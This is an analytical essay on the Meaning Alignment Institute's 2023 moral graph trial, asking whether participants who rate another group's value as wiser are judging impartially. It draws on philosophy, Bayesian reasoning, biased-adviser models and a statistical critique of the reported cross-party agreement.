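# Rating another group's value as wiser than one's own: is it impartial judgment or agreement?

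## Rating another person's value as wiser than your own

Moral graph elicitation is a method for collecting the public's moral values in a form that developers could use to train AI. Participants explain to a chatbot what they think matters in a difficult situation. They then read short stories about fictional people who gave up one value for another, and judge whether the change made the person wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute ran the first trial in 2023 with 500 Americans and a grant from OpenAI. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats often approved of the same changes, including changes away from values they had put forward themselves.

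One question in the trial came from an imagined ChatGPT user, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. One participant answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul, and that she would be committing murder. A language model scored the opening answers for ideology, and this one scored highest on the abortion question. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asked about personal experience, and the participant recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith and come to rely on the Bible for guidance. The chatbot used this to write a short statement titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. Other participants judged a different statement, titled "Faith-anchored personal growth", to be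 wiser. Under it, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

If a religious conservative ranked conscience above adherence to Christian teaching, the vote would be more surprising than the same vote from a secular liberal. Conservative believers have more reason than most people to want a chatbot that holds Christians to Christian teaching, so one who votes this way appears to have set that wish aside and judged the two values on their merits.

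Such a rating might also mean very little. Faith-anchored personal growth is still a religious value, and a believer can see it as a warmer description of what she already does. The participant in the interview had described this kind of growth, and it had led her away from being pro-choice. Neither value's statement takes a position on abortion, so a voter can approve of the move from Religious Adherence to faith-anchored growth without changing her view on it. Religious Adherence also didn't fully match what the participant believed. She accepted it only for fellow Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would have violated her own, but the chatbot ended the interview without adding that restriction. If she had later ranked Religious Adherence below another value, she would have been voting against a value she never fully held.

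### Cards, transitions and the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement like Religious Adherence a values card. A card has a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies, which are the things a person pays attention to when making a choice. The Religious Adherence card lists four policies: situations in which the user's beliefs guide their decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, and the consequences of departing from them.

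Only some of what people attend to belongs on a card. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will check that it is open and intimate enough to talk in. The intimacy is part of a value because the person cherishes it in the friendship, while the opening hours are only a means. Because cards record what people attend to, a single word such as "honesty" covers several values. One honest person watches for weak spots in the evidence for a claim, another for phrasings that a listener could misread, and another for a bodily sense that the words ring true.

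A transition is a move from choosing by one value to choosing by another. In the trial, GPT-4 selected pairs of cards that could plausibly be lesser and wiser versions of each other, and wrote a story for each transition. For a question about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, one transition went from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 first wrote that both values were really about a sense of achievement and personal growth, and then that the change had clarified that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. Next it converted the old attentional policies one at a time, so that strategies for instilling discipline became guiding people towards their passions. In the story, the narrator pushes through routines and ends up exhausted, then chats with a friend about astronomy and happily reads about it for hours. Each participant saw three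 stories, which the software picked for their closeness to the participant's own card.

Klingefjord and colleagues list the possible answers as yes, no and not sure. An earlier account of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, lists four: participants could call the move an increase in wisdom, a decrease in wisdom, or a change to an unrelated or parallel concern, or say they were unsure.

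An edge is an arrow from one card to another, and it records that the voters largely agreed. The researchers discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if the votes were scattered widely across the possible answers. Each edge has a context, a short phrase for the circumstances in which the comparison holds, such as "When motivation is an issue" for the arrow from discipline to curiosity.

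The cards and edges together make up the moral graph, formally a collection G = (S, C, U, V, E) of scenarios, contexts, users, values and edges. Each edge is an arrow pointing to the value judged wiser. In one part of the graph, participants judged that helping users find a mentor or explore their options was wiser than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and that helping them think critically about the viewpoints was wiser still. The researchers found the winning cards with PageRank, an algorithm first devised for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. A vote for B over A therefore also helps any card that other people have ranked above B, even if the voter never saw that card.

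### What "wiser" means here

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" narrowly. A person considers value B wiser than value A in some context if, once they have learned to choose by B, they no longer need to choose by A there. This might be because B clarified what was really important about A, or because B struck the right balance between A and other things that matter. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which described the design before the trial, gives a shorter version in which it is enough to consider B and there is no need to consider both.

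This doesn't require B to be the best value there is, or anyone to know what would make a value best. That feature comes from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. His *Explanation and Practical Reason* begins with a common despair about moral argument. In the dispute over abortion, for example, each side rests on something it finds self-evident, and neither can budge the other. If reason could settle a dispute only through a criterion that both sides accept and that proves one of them right, many moral disputes would be hopeless. Taylor replies that people can often assess the move from one position to another without first assessing each position, whereas a football result depends on two separate scores. He imagines that Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has assumed that love and resentment exclude each other. When Joe sees that a person can feel both,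 he becomes certain that he loves her. He trusts his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and he needs no outside standard.

Taylor says such an argument can show that Y is better than X, but that some Z may still be better than Y. The argument also assumes that if moving from X to Y is a real gain in understanding, nobody can tell a similarly plausible story in which a person gains by moving from Y to X. He accepts that some differences between people from very different cultures may be too great for this kind of reasoning to resolve.

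The asymmetry is a demanding test for the trial's stories. One could easily write a story about a person who chased every enthusiasm, finished nothing, and learned from a patient music teacher that curiosity comes to nothing without discipline. A participant who has read only the astronomy story cannot know whether this reverse story would have been just as convincing. A relativist could add that people who vouch for their own change of values judge it by the values they ended up with, and that someone who changed in the opposite direction might feel equally sure.

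The other half of the definition, about balance, comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, asks how anyone can weigh considerations as different as cost, taste and healthfulness and still reach one verdict. She proposes that the verdict appeals to a more comprehensive value, which has the competing considerations as parts and determines how much each counts. For example, a hiring committee may find one philosopher more original and insightful, and another clearer and more sensitive to history. If the committee decides that the original one is better all things considered, it is judging by philosophical talent, which includes all of these qualities and explains why originality counts for so much against historical sensitivity. Many comprehensive values have no name. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang thinks this is typical of those that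 combine moral concerns with a person's own interests, and that it makes them easy to overlook. Okapal disputes her arguments for comprehensive values in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*.

"More comprehensive" does not mean vaguer or more general, and the trial's researchers did not want arrows that ran towards ever broader cards. Even so, discipline and curiosity are an awkward example of what Chang has in mind. A value that contained discipline as a part would give it some weight, but the narrator with the astronomy books concludes that discipline was not needed at all. The story fits Taylor better, since the narrator wanted achievement all along and found a better way to it. A parent whose son still has homework to hand in might reasonably think that he needs both discipline and curiosity.

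Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish gains in wisdom from what they call shifts in focus, and illustrate the difference with the parenting cards. Discipline and curiosity both aim at a sense of achievement, and participants judged curiosity more effective, so moving from discipline to curiosity counts as a gain. A parent who moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment has decided that some other good matters, but has not learned anything about the good that curiosity served. Participants did not think either of these two values was better.

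How firm this line is depends on how one describes the values. Curiosity and a healthy family environment would share an underlying good if someone described both as being about a child who thrives, and GPT-4 began each story by finding a shared good of that kind. It did so only for pairs it had already grouped as related, which helps keep the line firm. But because GPT-4 also did the grouping, it strongly influenced which moves could look like gains before any participant voted.

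### What a yes can express

The definition of "wiser" concerns a person who has learned to choose by the new value and finds the old one unnecessary. Participants instead judged whether somebody else had become wiser, in the ordinary sense of the word, and they could say yes for several reasons.

People may have different reasons for voting that someone became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity. One voter may simply like Igniting Curiosity more, perhaps because it sounds kinder. A teacher who has relied on curiosity for twenty years may vote yes because the card describes what she already believes. Somebody with no settled opinion about either value may vote yes because the story of burning out on routines and falling in love with astronomy is plausible, and the narrator is happier at the end. A father who has always relied on discipline may ask himself what he wanted from it, realise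 that curiosity secures the same thing, and conclude that he could stop attending to discipline when his son lacks motivation. Only the father has judged the value wiser in the sense that the researchers intend, but all four add the same vote to the graph.

The trial offers some protection against the first two readings. The researchers asked participants about wisdom rather than preference, hoping to draw attention away from personal and party advantage, though the wording could not ensure this. They also recorded the card each participant wrote, so an analyst can identify votes for a person's own card, but people hold many more values than a fifteen-minute session will bring out.

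A plausible story is harder to guard against, because GPT-4 was instructed to make every transition look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that there is "no guarantee" that participants understand "wiser" as it was defined, and they call for further work on how much a convincing story can sway people. The Meaning Alignment Institute nevertheless concluded in its account of the trial that participants had put aside their ideological affiliations and self-interest to focus on what is best overall.

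When people rate a value they do not hold as wiser than their own, they may be judging impartially, in which case they would give the same answer whichever of the two values they held. Or they may be calling the other value wiser because it agrees with something they already thought.

Participants' sense of having been fair cannot show whether their ratings were impartial, because psychologists have described several ways people misjudge their own judgment. Naive realism is the tendency to think that one sees things as they are and that people who disagree must be uninformed, irrational or biased. The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's choices and views. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others' judgments than in one's own.

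## What an endorsement against one's own value can prove in theory

Voters' own sense of fairness is poor evidence, but an observer may still learn something from the direction of a vote. People give more weight to advice that goes against the adviser's known leaning. A president learns more when a general who usually favours force argues against an attack than when a pacifist does. Political scientists have worked out when this is reasonable, and their reasoning also applies, though less fully, to a person who ranks someone else's value above her own.

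### Advisers with known leanings

Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985) modelled a rational decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice. Myers's *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) applied the model to foreign policy and stressed that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model that builds on Calvert's, from *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997). A policy maker must decide whether to go ahead with a project whose net benefit, θ, is equally likely to be any value from −t to t. An adviser knows θ but also has a publicly known leaning, a, which is positive if she is inclined towards the project and negative if she is inclined against it. The project is worth a + θ to her, so she recommends it whenever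 θ is at least −a. The policy maker hears only yes or no, and after a yes knows that θ lies between −a and t, so the policy maker's best estimate is the midpoint, (t − a)/2.

Let t be 10. A hostile adviser with a leaning of −6 says yes only if the benefit is at least 6, so her yes raises the policy maker's estimate from 0 to 8. A friendly adviser with a leaning of +6 says yes if the benefit is above −6, so her yes raises the estimate only to 2. A no from the hostile adviser lowers the estimate to −2, and a no from the friendly one lowers it to −8. The hostile adviser's yes is more informative than her no, but she says yes only one time in five.

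In this model the policy maker learns most from an adviser who shares her leaning, because that adviser says yes exactly when the policy maker would want to go ahead. The model therefore doesn't imply that people should prefer hostile advisers. Calvert had also concluded that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out sources that lean her own way. A leaning can be too strong to be useful, since an adviser with a leaning of −12 would want to stop the project whatever its benefit, and the policy maker would have no reason to listen to that adviser.

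Letterie and Swank then add a parliament that must approve the project and whose median member dislikes it. If that dislike may be strong, the policy maker does better with an adviser whose views are closer to the parliament's than those of the adviser she would choose just to inform herself. Similarly, a company that wants the public to accept its chatbot's values has a reason to cite conservatives who approve of a value that liberals like, whether or not their approval is the best guide to which value is wiser.

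Voters seem to reason about newspapers in roughly this way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, assume that a paper endorses the Democratic candidate when its evidence about the candidates' quality passes a threshold, p, which is higher for papers further to the right. A rational reader should then change her estimate of the candidates in proportion to φ(p)/(1 − Φ(p)), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the normal curve. This ratio is about 0.29 for a paper one standard deviation to the left and about 1.53 for one equally far to the right, so a Democratic endorsement from the right-leaning paper should move the reader about five times as far.

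To test this, Knight and Chiang used daily surveys of 32,014 people around the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, and compared readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. Readers became more likely to support the endorsed candidate, and the effect grew with the credibility of the endorsement. Endorsements from extremely biased papers had little or no influence. The study is about how much readers trust a surprising endorsement, and it leaves open whether surprising endorsements picked better candidates.

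### Statements against interest

American law has a rule based on a similar idea. Federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, lets a court admit such a statement from someone who is unavailable to testify if it ran so strongly against that person's own interests that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it. For example, it might have cost the speaker money or property, or exposed them to prosecution.

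In Williamson v. United States (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court explained the exception by the common-sense idea that even people who are not very honest rarely incriminate themselves falsely. The Court also read the exception narrowly, as covering only the self-incriminating remarks within a confession. If a suspect admits to driving the car and adds that a friend planned the robbery, the exception covers his admission but not his accusation.

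The same narrow reading is useful for values cards. Suppose a conservative Christian votes that the move from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth" made someone wiser. She concedes that a believer's own conscience deserves more room, which goes against her leaning. The new card also keeps faith at the centre, which she can accept without conceding anything. Her vote is therefore some evidence for giving conscience more room, but not for a chatbot leaving religion out of the conversation.

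The legal reasoning applies only in part, because a confession can send a person to prison, while a survey participant who praises a rival value loses nothing and may enjoy feeling fair-minded. Her endorsement is surprising mostly because she has been choosing by another value and presumably thinks well of it. Her situation is closer to the legal case if she also has a stake in the outcome, as a conservative believer might.

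Even a confession may not be enough by itself. When one side in a criminal trial offers a statement that exposed the speaker to prosecution, the rule also requires corroboration. In a case before the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, a defendant named McClinton relied on such statements but failed to produce the people who had supposedly heard them, so the statements lacked adequate corroboration.

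### How much one vote should change an estimate

A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of evidence as a number. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule gives the effect on someone's opinion:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, before anyone votes, the odds are even that "Igniting Curiosity" is a wiser value than "Inspiring Discipline" when a child lacks motivation. All the probabilities in this example are hypothetical.

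A father who has always relied on discipline reads the two cards. He would endorse the move to curiosity with probability 0.6 if curiosity is wiser and 0.2 if it is not. If he says yes, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability that curiosity is wiser rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

A teacher who has relied on curiosity for twenty years would say yes with probability 0.95 if curiosity is wiser and 0.8 if it is not. The ratio is about 1.19, so her yes raises the probability that curiosity is wiser only to about 0.54, because she would probably have said yes either way. A no from her would lower it to 0.2, while a no from the father would lower it only to 0.33. The same pattern holds for the hostile and friendly advisers.

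The father's vote is strong evidence only because he would seldom say yes by mistake. Suppose he reads a moving story about a parent who gave up discipline, and it raises his probability of saying yes to 0.9 if the other value is wiser and to 0.75 if it is not. His ratio falls to 1.2, and his yes leaves the probability that the other value is wiser at about 0.55, hardly higher than the teacher's yes does. The experiment would still record him as voting against his own value.

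In their study of how people judge sources of information, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separate a source's expertise, which they compare to the slope of a line, from its bias, which they compare to the intercept. Expertise is how closely people think the source's reports track the truth, and bias is how far they expect the reports to run too high or too low. The story changes both in the father. He is more likely to say yes whatever the truth is, and he is worse at telling a good change from a bad one, because the gap between his two probabilities narrows from 40 percentage points to 15.

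Endorsements from both sides can be stronger evidence than a single endorsement. Suppose the father has a neighbour who thinks parents should leave children alone to find their own interests. She is as reluctant as he is to endorse Igniting Curiosity, but for the opposite reason, and her probabilities are also 0.6 and 0.2. If both endorse it, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, their ratios multiply to 9 and the probability rises to 0.9.

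If instead a single sentence in the story decides both votes, so that they always match, the neighbour's vote adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.75. In an intermediate case, a common influence decides both votes half the time and the two people vote independently the other half. The chance of two yeses is then 0.48 if curiosity is wiser and 0.12 if it is not. The ratio is 4, so the probability is 0.8.

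A second opinion on a value is useful when it comes from someone who would go wrong for different reasons, and political opposition doesn't guarantee that. A Republican and a Democrat who read the same story by GPT-4 could both fall for the same flattering description, even though they disagree about taxes. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) describes a related problem, in which a leader may have to choose between an ally whose information is redundant and a more biased adviser who knows more.

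The number of people who voted also matters. Suppose ten fathers who rely on discipline vote independently, and a researcher reports that at least one of them endorsed curiosity. The probability of this is 0.89 even if curiosity is not wiser, and almost 1 if it is, so the report is very weak evidence that curiosity is wiser. The share of fathers who endorsed it is much more useful, because we would expect about six in ten if curiosity is wiser and about two in ten if it is not.

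Nobody knows the real probabilities for any group of voters. In an example from Birnbaum and Stegner, post-mortems often confirm a doctor's diagnoses, which gives people a reason to trust the next one. Judgments about wisdom have no such check. As a partial substitute, researchers could write equally polished stories about changes that almost everyone considers bad, such as a nurse coming to value speed over her patients' dignity, and count how many people approve of the changes.

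The starting odds can also be disputed. GPT-4 had already screened the pairs for plausibility, which could justify odds better than even. But someone certain that no value is wiser than any other would start with odds of zero, and no number of votes would change her mind.

### Whether the voter was impartial

The father's endorsement is evidence that curiosity is wiser. Whether he judged impartially is a separate question, and the answer depends on what impartiality means.

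The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses several accounts of impartiality. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that when our interests conflict with another person's, we must look at both "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either side. In 1952, Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who is disinterested (has no particular interests), dispassionate (can't feel emotions), and knows all the nonmoral facts that bear on the judgment. Bernard Gert defined impartiality more formally: a person is impartial towards a group in some respect if her actions in that respect aren't influenced by which members gain or lose from them.

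Gert's definition is useful here because it requires one to specify in what respect a person is impartial, and between whom. A professor can be impartial between job candidates and between her own children, but in different ways, since merit matters only for the candidates. For the moral graph, a rater is impartial in the relevant sense if she would have given the same judgment whichever of the two values she held. She could still be partial in other ways, for instance towards cards with warmer wording.

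The trial's stories put the participant partly in the position of Smith's third person. The character who changes is fictional, so the participant has no connection with them. But the participant may hold one of the two values herself, which would make her a party to the comparison.

By this standard the father in the example is not impartial. If curiosity is wiser, he says yes with probability 0.6, but he would say yes with probability 0.95 if he had held curiosity for twenty years, as the teacher has. His vote is still evidence that curiosity is wiser, because he approved of it despite leaning towards discipline. Similarly, a referee who favours the home team is probably right when he awards a penalty against it, even though he is biased. The argument from surprise can therefore support the claim that the new value is wiser without showing that anyone judged impartially.

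A single vote can't show impartiality, because impartiality depends on what the same person would have said if she had held the other value. Comparing people who value discipline with similar people who value curiosity would give better evidence. If both groups endorsed the same moves at the same rate, it would suggest that a person's own value makes little difference to how she votes. Some people are also biased against their own side. A believer who is anxious not to seem dogmatic might approve of every move away from religious authority, and she would be no more impartial than a believer who rejected them all.

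### Whether an impartial voter would be right

Impartial people can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who has repeatedly promised a family heirloom to one son, then flips a coin to decide whether he or his brother gets it. The coin flip is impartial between the brothers, but it gives the promise no weight. A participant who flipped a coin for every story would also be impartial. She would say yes half the time whether or not the new value was wiser, so her likelihood ratio would be 1.

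Firth's observer does better than a coin because of what she knows. One could also require her to be compassionate and wise, which would answer critics who doubt that an observer without feelings could judge well. But defining her as someone who always judges correctly would make the definition circular, because her approval then wouldn't help anyone find out which judgments are correct.

Jason Kawall describes some philosophers' theories on which an ideal observer's approval makes an action right, rather than just showing that it is right. On such a theory, the observer's judgment can't be wrong. The trial's participants could still be wrong, because they knew only what they had learned from the cards, the stories and their own lives.

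John Stuart Mill set a more practical standard in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel obliged to. He also held that people who know only one are not competent to compare them. Mill was writing about pleasures, but requiring experience of both also makes sense for values, and it fits the trial's definition of "wiser", which assumes experience of the new value.

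The father fails Mill's test if he has never tried relying on curiosity, and the teacher fails it if she has never relied on discipline. A mother who raised one child by discipline and the next by curiosity would pass. But if she now lives by curiosity, one would expect her to endorse it, so her endorsement may carry little more weight than the teacher's.

So the people whose votes are surprising tend to know only one of the values, and the people who know both have mostly chosen between them. A parent who had tried both, gone back to discipline and still called curiosity wiser would be a competent judge casting a surprising vote, but such parents must be rare, since they would be living by the value they think less wise.

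Klingefjord and colleagues reject this kind of requirement, though they don't discuss Mill. They found that participants mostly agreed about the direction of the transitions, and conclude that people can assess moral reasoning without having lived through it. They compare the stories to the discussions in deliberative democracy, in which people learn from one another before they vote. Because people can assess moral reasoning in this way, the researchers also hope that people, or weaker AI systems under human supervision, might be able to check the reasoning of an AI far more capable than humans if it proposed new values and new arrows for the graph.

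They are right that someone without children can follow the reasoning in the story about discipline and curiosity. But she can't tell whether appealing to a child's curiosity gets the homework done, or what a family loses when it stops insisting on routine. The story only asserts that things went well.

In the trial, GPT-4 made up the narrator, whereas in a citizens' discussion a participant might hear the story from a parent who had tried the approach and could answer questions. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real accounts from users' conversations could one day replace the generated stories, which would help. The agreement they found supports their view less strongly, since readers of the same story may agree because they make the same mistake.

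### Whether being right gives a value authority

Even if curiosity is the wiser value for an unmotivated child, it doesn't follow that a company may build it into a chatbot that advises millions of parents, many of whom disagree. The trial's definition of "wiser" doesn't cover what other people must accept. A doctor can be right about a treatment and still need the patient's consent. An elected legislature can also have the authority to pass a mistaken law, so authority doesn't depend on being right.

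Klingefjord and colleagues accept that this is a separate requirement. Their six criteria for a good set of values to train AI on include both legitimacy and getting wiser results as more people take part. By legitimacy they mean that the people affected should recognise and endorse the values. They add that how one reaches an answer matters as well as whether it is good, and they distinguish input legitimacy, which requires people to believe that the process consulted the right group and counted its views properly, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the results seem good and fair. They did not ask whether people thought the trial had consulted the right group.

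### Rival explanations for the same vote

A participant may vote against her own card because she is only weakly attached to it, a reason that is easy to overlook. When a language model judged that a new card expressed the same value as an existing one, the trial's software often gave the participant the existing card, so the card she confirmed was not always written from her own words. If the father had only half-believed in discipline, his probabilities might have been 0.8 and 0.5, and his yes would have raised the probability that curiosity is wiser to about 0.62 instead of 0.75.

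The explanations lead to different predictions, many of which researchers could test by changing the stories, the cards or the order of the questions.

| Explanation | Why the rater says yes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking wisdom | She sees that the new value secures what the old one was for, or balances it with something else that matters. | Most raters reject an equally polished story about a change for the worse, and most reject a story that runs from the new value back to the old one. |
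| Already agreeing | She held the new value before she read the story. | She would choose the new value if researchers asked her beforehand. Rewriting the story makes little difference, and people who hold only the old value seldom say yes. |
| Reading one's own value into the card | She takes the new card's wording to mean what she already believes. | Supporters explain the card in incompatible ways, and support falls when the card spells out a case that divides them. |
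| Weak attachment to the card | The card she is voting against never expressed her value well. | People who had reservations about their card vote against it most often, and they accept many different replacements. |
| Going along with the story | The narrator seems happier and more mature at the end. | The same raters also approve of a well-written story that runs the other way, and support falls when they see the two cards without a story. |

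## How Republicans and Democrats voted in the 2023 moral graph trial

The trial's votes should help decide between these explanations. The Meaning Alignment Institute reported in October 2023 that Republicans and Democrats put forward slightly different values. It also found many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat who had voted for different cards then both judged the same third card wiser. Neither that report nor the 2024 paper gives the number of Republicans and Democrats who voted each way on any transition, so readers have to infer from the trial's design how much agreement the finding implies.

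### How the trial ran

OpenAI paid for the trial through a programme that gave $100,000 to each of ten teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans on the paid-study website Prolific, matched to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Joe Edelman, one of the paper's three authors, described the sample as evenly split between Republicans and Democrats in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024). A sample that matched the country would also include many independents, so each party probably supplied fewer than 250 people. OpenAI reported in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) that some of the ten teams found online recruits more optimistic about AI, and that the optimists also tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behave.

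Participants chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. Two were the Christian girl's question about abortion and the parent's question about homework. The third was a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters who stormed the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021.

The interview with GPT-4 took about eight minutes. If a participant answered with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protected, when they had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a values card. The software merged similar cards, and 95% of the participants asked about their merged card felt well represented by it.

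Participants then saw other people's cards and picked the ones they thought ChatGPT would be wise to consider. The software gathered the 12 cards with the highest share of votes and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. The three transition stories came last. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and the trial produced 85 cards and 100 arrows.

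The stories didn't have to include the participant's own card. The Meaning Alignment Institute's design, published before the trial, had each participant judge whether another value was more comprehensive than their own. In the trial itself, the software only looked for stories close to the participant's card. GPT-4 wrote stories continuously as cards came in, so a participant with a new card may have found no story about it and judged a move between two other people's values instead. Such a vote can't show that the participant rated another value above their own. The researchers don't say how many votes were like this.

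### From votes to arrows

The two accounts differ on both the possible answers and the rules for drawing an arrow. In the 2023 report, opposition from a substantial minority or widely scattered answers was enough to rule out an arrow, while the 2024 paper required only a majority.

A majority rule and the 2023 rules could give very different results. If 11 of 21 people called a transition an increase in wisdom and 10 called it a decrease, a majority rule would draw the arrow, but the 2023 rules would discard it. Because participants could answer only yes, no or not sure, the researchers also couldn't distinguish people who thought a move made the narrator less wise from people who thought the two values were unrelated.

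The cut-offs Edelman gave in the interview fit the stricter rules. He said the team dropped an arrow if even 10% of voters thought it pointed the opposite way, or if about a third gave no clear answer or otherwise doubted that there was a direction. The team also hid arrows that too few people had judged. He said they had tried different thresholds and he wasn't sure these were the right ones. The paper's majority rule may be a shorter description of the same procedure. Neither the 2023 report nor the paper explains why the report counts 71 candidate arrows and the paper counts 100 finished ones.

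Edelman also said that the team tried to generate stories running in both directions. If they managed this for most pairs, they would partly meet Taylor's condition about reverse stories. The useful figure would be how often people approved of the stories in both directions, but neither written account reports it.

There is some reason to worry about that figure. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five changed people's judgments, whether or not it came with an argument. A transition story is less direct than advice because it describes what a fictional person learned and leaves the reader to judge. But it also shows which value the wiser person adopted, and some readers may follow that alone.

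### What "97% agreement" counts

Edelman told the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, that the team had to throw out about 3% of the arrows, which he summed up as 97% agreement among Republicans and Democrats. The figure probably comes from the 2023 report, in which 2 of 71 candidate arrows failed because voters disagreed about the direction, leaving 69 (97.2%). It is unrelated to the 97% of participants who reached a values card.

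Edelman's 97% is the share of arrows the researchers kept, not the share of people who agreed. Under his cut-offs, an arrow could pass with roughly two-thirds of its voters approving, as long as few of the others thought it pointed the wrong way. The figure would still be 97% if every arrow they kept had only just passed.

The 71 candidates were also a selected group, because GPT-4 had already screened the pairs and only those with enough votes counted. If the 85 cards were spread evenly over the three questions, there would be about 1,160 possible pairs within the questions, and the 100 arrows cover fewer than one in ten of them. Nobody knows whether participants would have agreed as often about the rest, some of which would be shifts in focus, like the one from curiosity to a healthy family environment.

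Klingefjord and colleagues similarly report leaving about 4% of conflicts unresolved. They say the rate is low partly because conflicts between values are often illusory, either because one side has offered a slogan or because the two values suit different contexts. That may be right, but screening for compatible pairs in advance would also produce a low rate.

### The search for cross-party agreement

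The evidence for cross-party agreement comes from a database query that the institute describes in a footnote. The researchers searched for cases in which a Republican voted for card A and voted that card C was wiser than A, while a Democrat voted for card B and voted that C was wiser than B.

The two voters in such a case have judged different transitions. For example, a Republican might vote for a card about finding wise mentors, and a Democrat for one about letting people make their own choices. The Republican then approves of a move from mentors to thinking critically, and the Democrat approves of a move from free choice to thinking critically. Both rate thinking critically as wiser than the value they started with, but neither has judged whether the other's starting value is wiser than their own. An impartial judge would have to be able to rank an opponent's value above her own when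 it deserved it, and the query does not search for voters who did so.

The query also doesn't show who wrote card C. If it came from an interview with a Republican, the Democrat endorsed a value from the other side, but the Republican only preferred one conservative's value to another's.

Voting for card A is also a weaker commitment than holding the value on it. In the institute's design, a vote indicates that the participant thinks a consideration applies to the question. Participants saw six cards on the voting screen and picked about 38% of them, or two or three out of six. A Republican who voted for A might have written a different card and ticked A as one of several sensible ideas. If she also ticked C, her later judgment that C is wiser than A would only rank two cards she already liked.

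The number of cases is also hard to interpret, because one Republican and one Democrat are enough to make a case. Suppose four Republicans had voted for A and then judged the move to C, four Democrats had done the same with B, and each of the eight had a 0.3 probability of approving. The chance that at least one of the four Republicans approves is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76, and the same holds for the Democrats. The chance that at least one person in each group approves is therefore about 0.58. The search would find cross-party agreement more often than not, even though each person would probably reject the move. If three people on each side did approve, a query that lists pairs of people would return nine cases from six voters.

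This worry is smaller where the moves from A to C and from B to C both became arrows, since at least a clear majority of voters approved of each. The institute says that two sides meet at one value like this in many places in the finished graph, and it marks those cards in blue. It doesn't say how many voters from each party approved of the arrows.

The institute released a data export and a link to the query's results with its report, so an analyst could run a better test. The analyst could keep only the participants who wrote card A or B themselves and leave out anyone who had already ticked C. The test would then compare how often two Republicans who start from different cards converge on a third with how often a Republican and a Democrat do. If mixed pairs converged about as often as same-party pairs, party would seem to make little difference to these judgments. If they converged much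 less often, the headline would be misleading, even though there might still be "many instances" of agreement.

The moral graph trial lacks a breakdown of support by party, but another team in OpenAI's programme, Collective Dialogues, reported one. It found that every policy guideline its American participants produced had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

### About ten voters per party

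The 500 participants had three stories each, so they cast at most 1,500 votes on transitions. That averages at most 21 votes for each of the 71 candidate arrows, and fewer if some votes went to transitions without enough data to count. For the 100 arrows in the paper, the average is at most 15. An average arrow would therefore have at most about ten voters from each party.

Ten voters give only a rough estimate of a whole party's views. If eight of ten Republicans approve of a move, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such Republicans who would approve runs from 44% to 97%. If all ten approve, it still runs from 69% to 100%. Comparisons between the parties are even less precise. If nine of ten Democrats and six of ten Republicans approved, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.3, so the trial couldn't distinguish a 30-percentage-point gap on a single arrow from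 chance.

The cut-offs limit open opposition better than they guarantee approval. Suppose 11 Democrats and 10 Republicans vote on an arrow. If every Democrat says yes, the arrow could pass with only four Republicans saying yes, provided that most of the other six were unsure or thought the values unrelated. An arrow could also pass despite open opposition. The 10% rule allows up to two of 21 voters to say that a move makes people less wise. If a quarter of Republicans and no Democrats would say this, a group of ten Republicans would give two or fewer such answers about 53% of the time.

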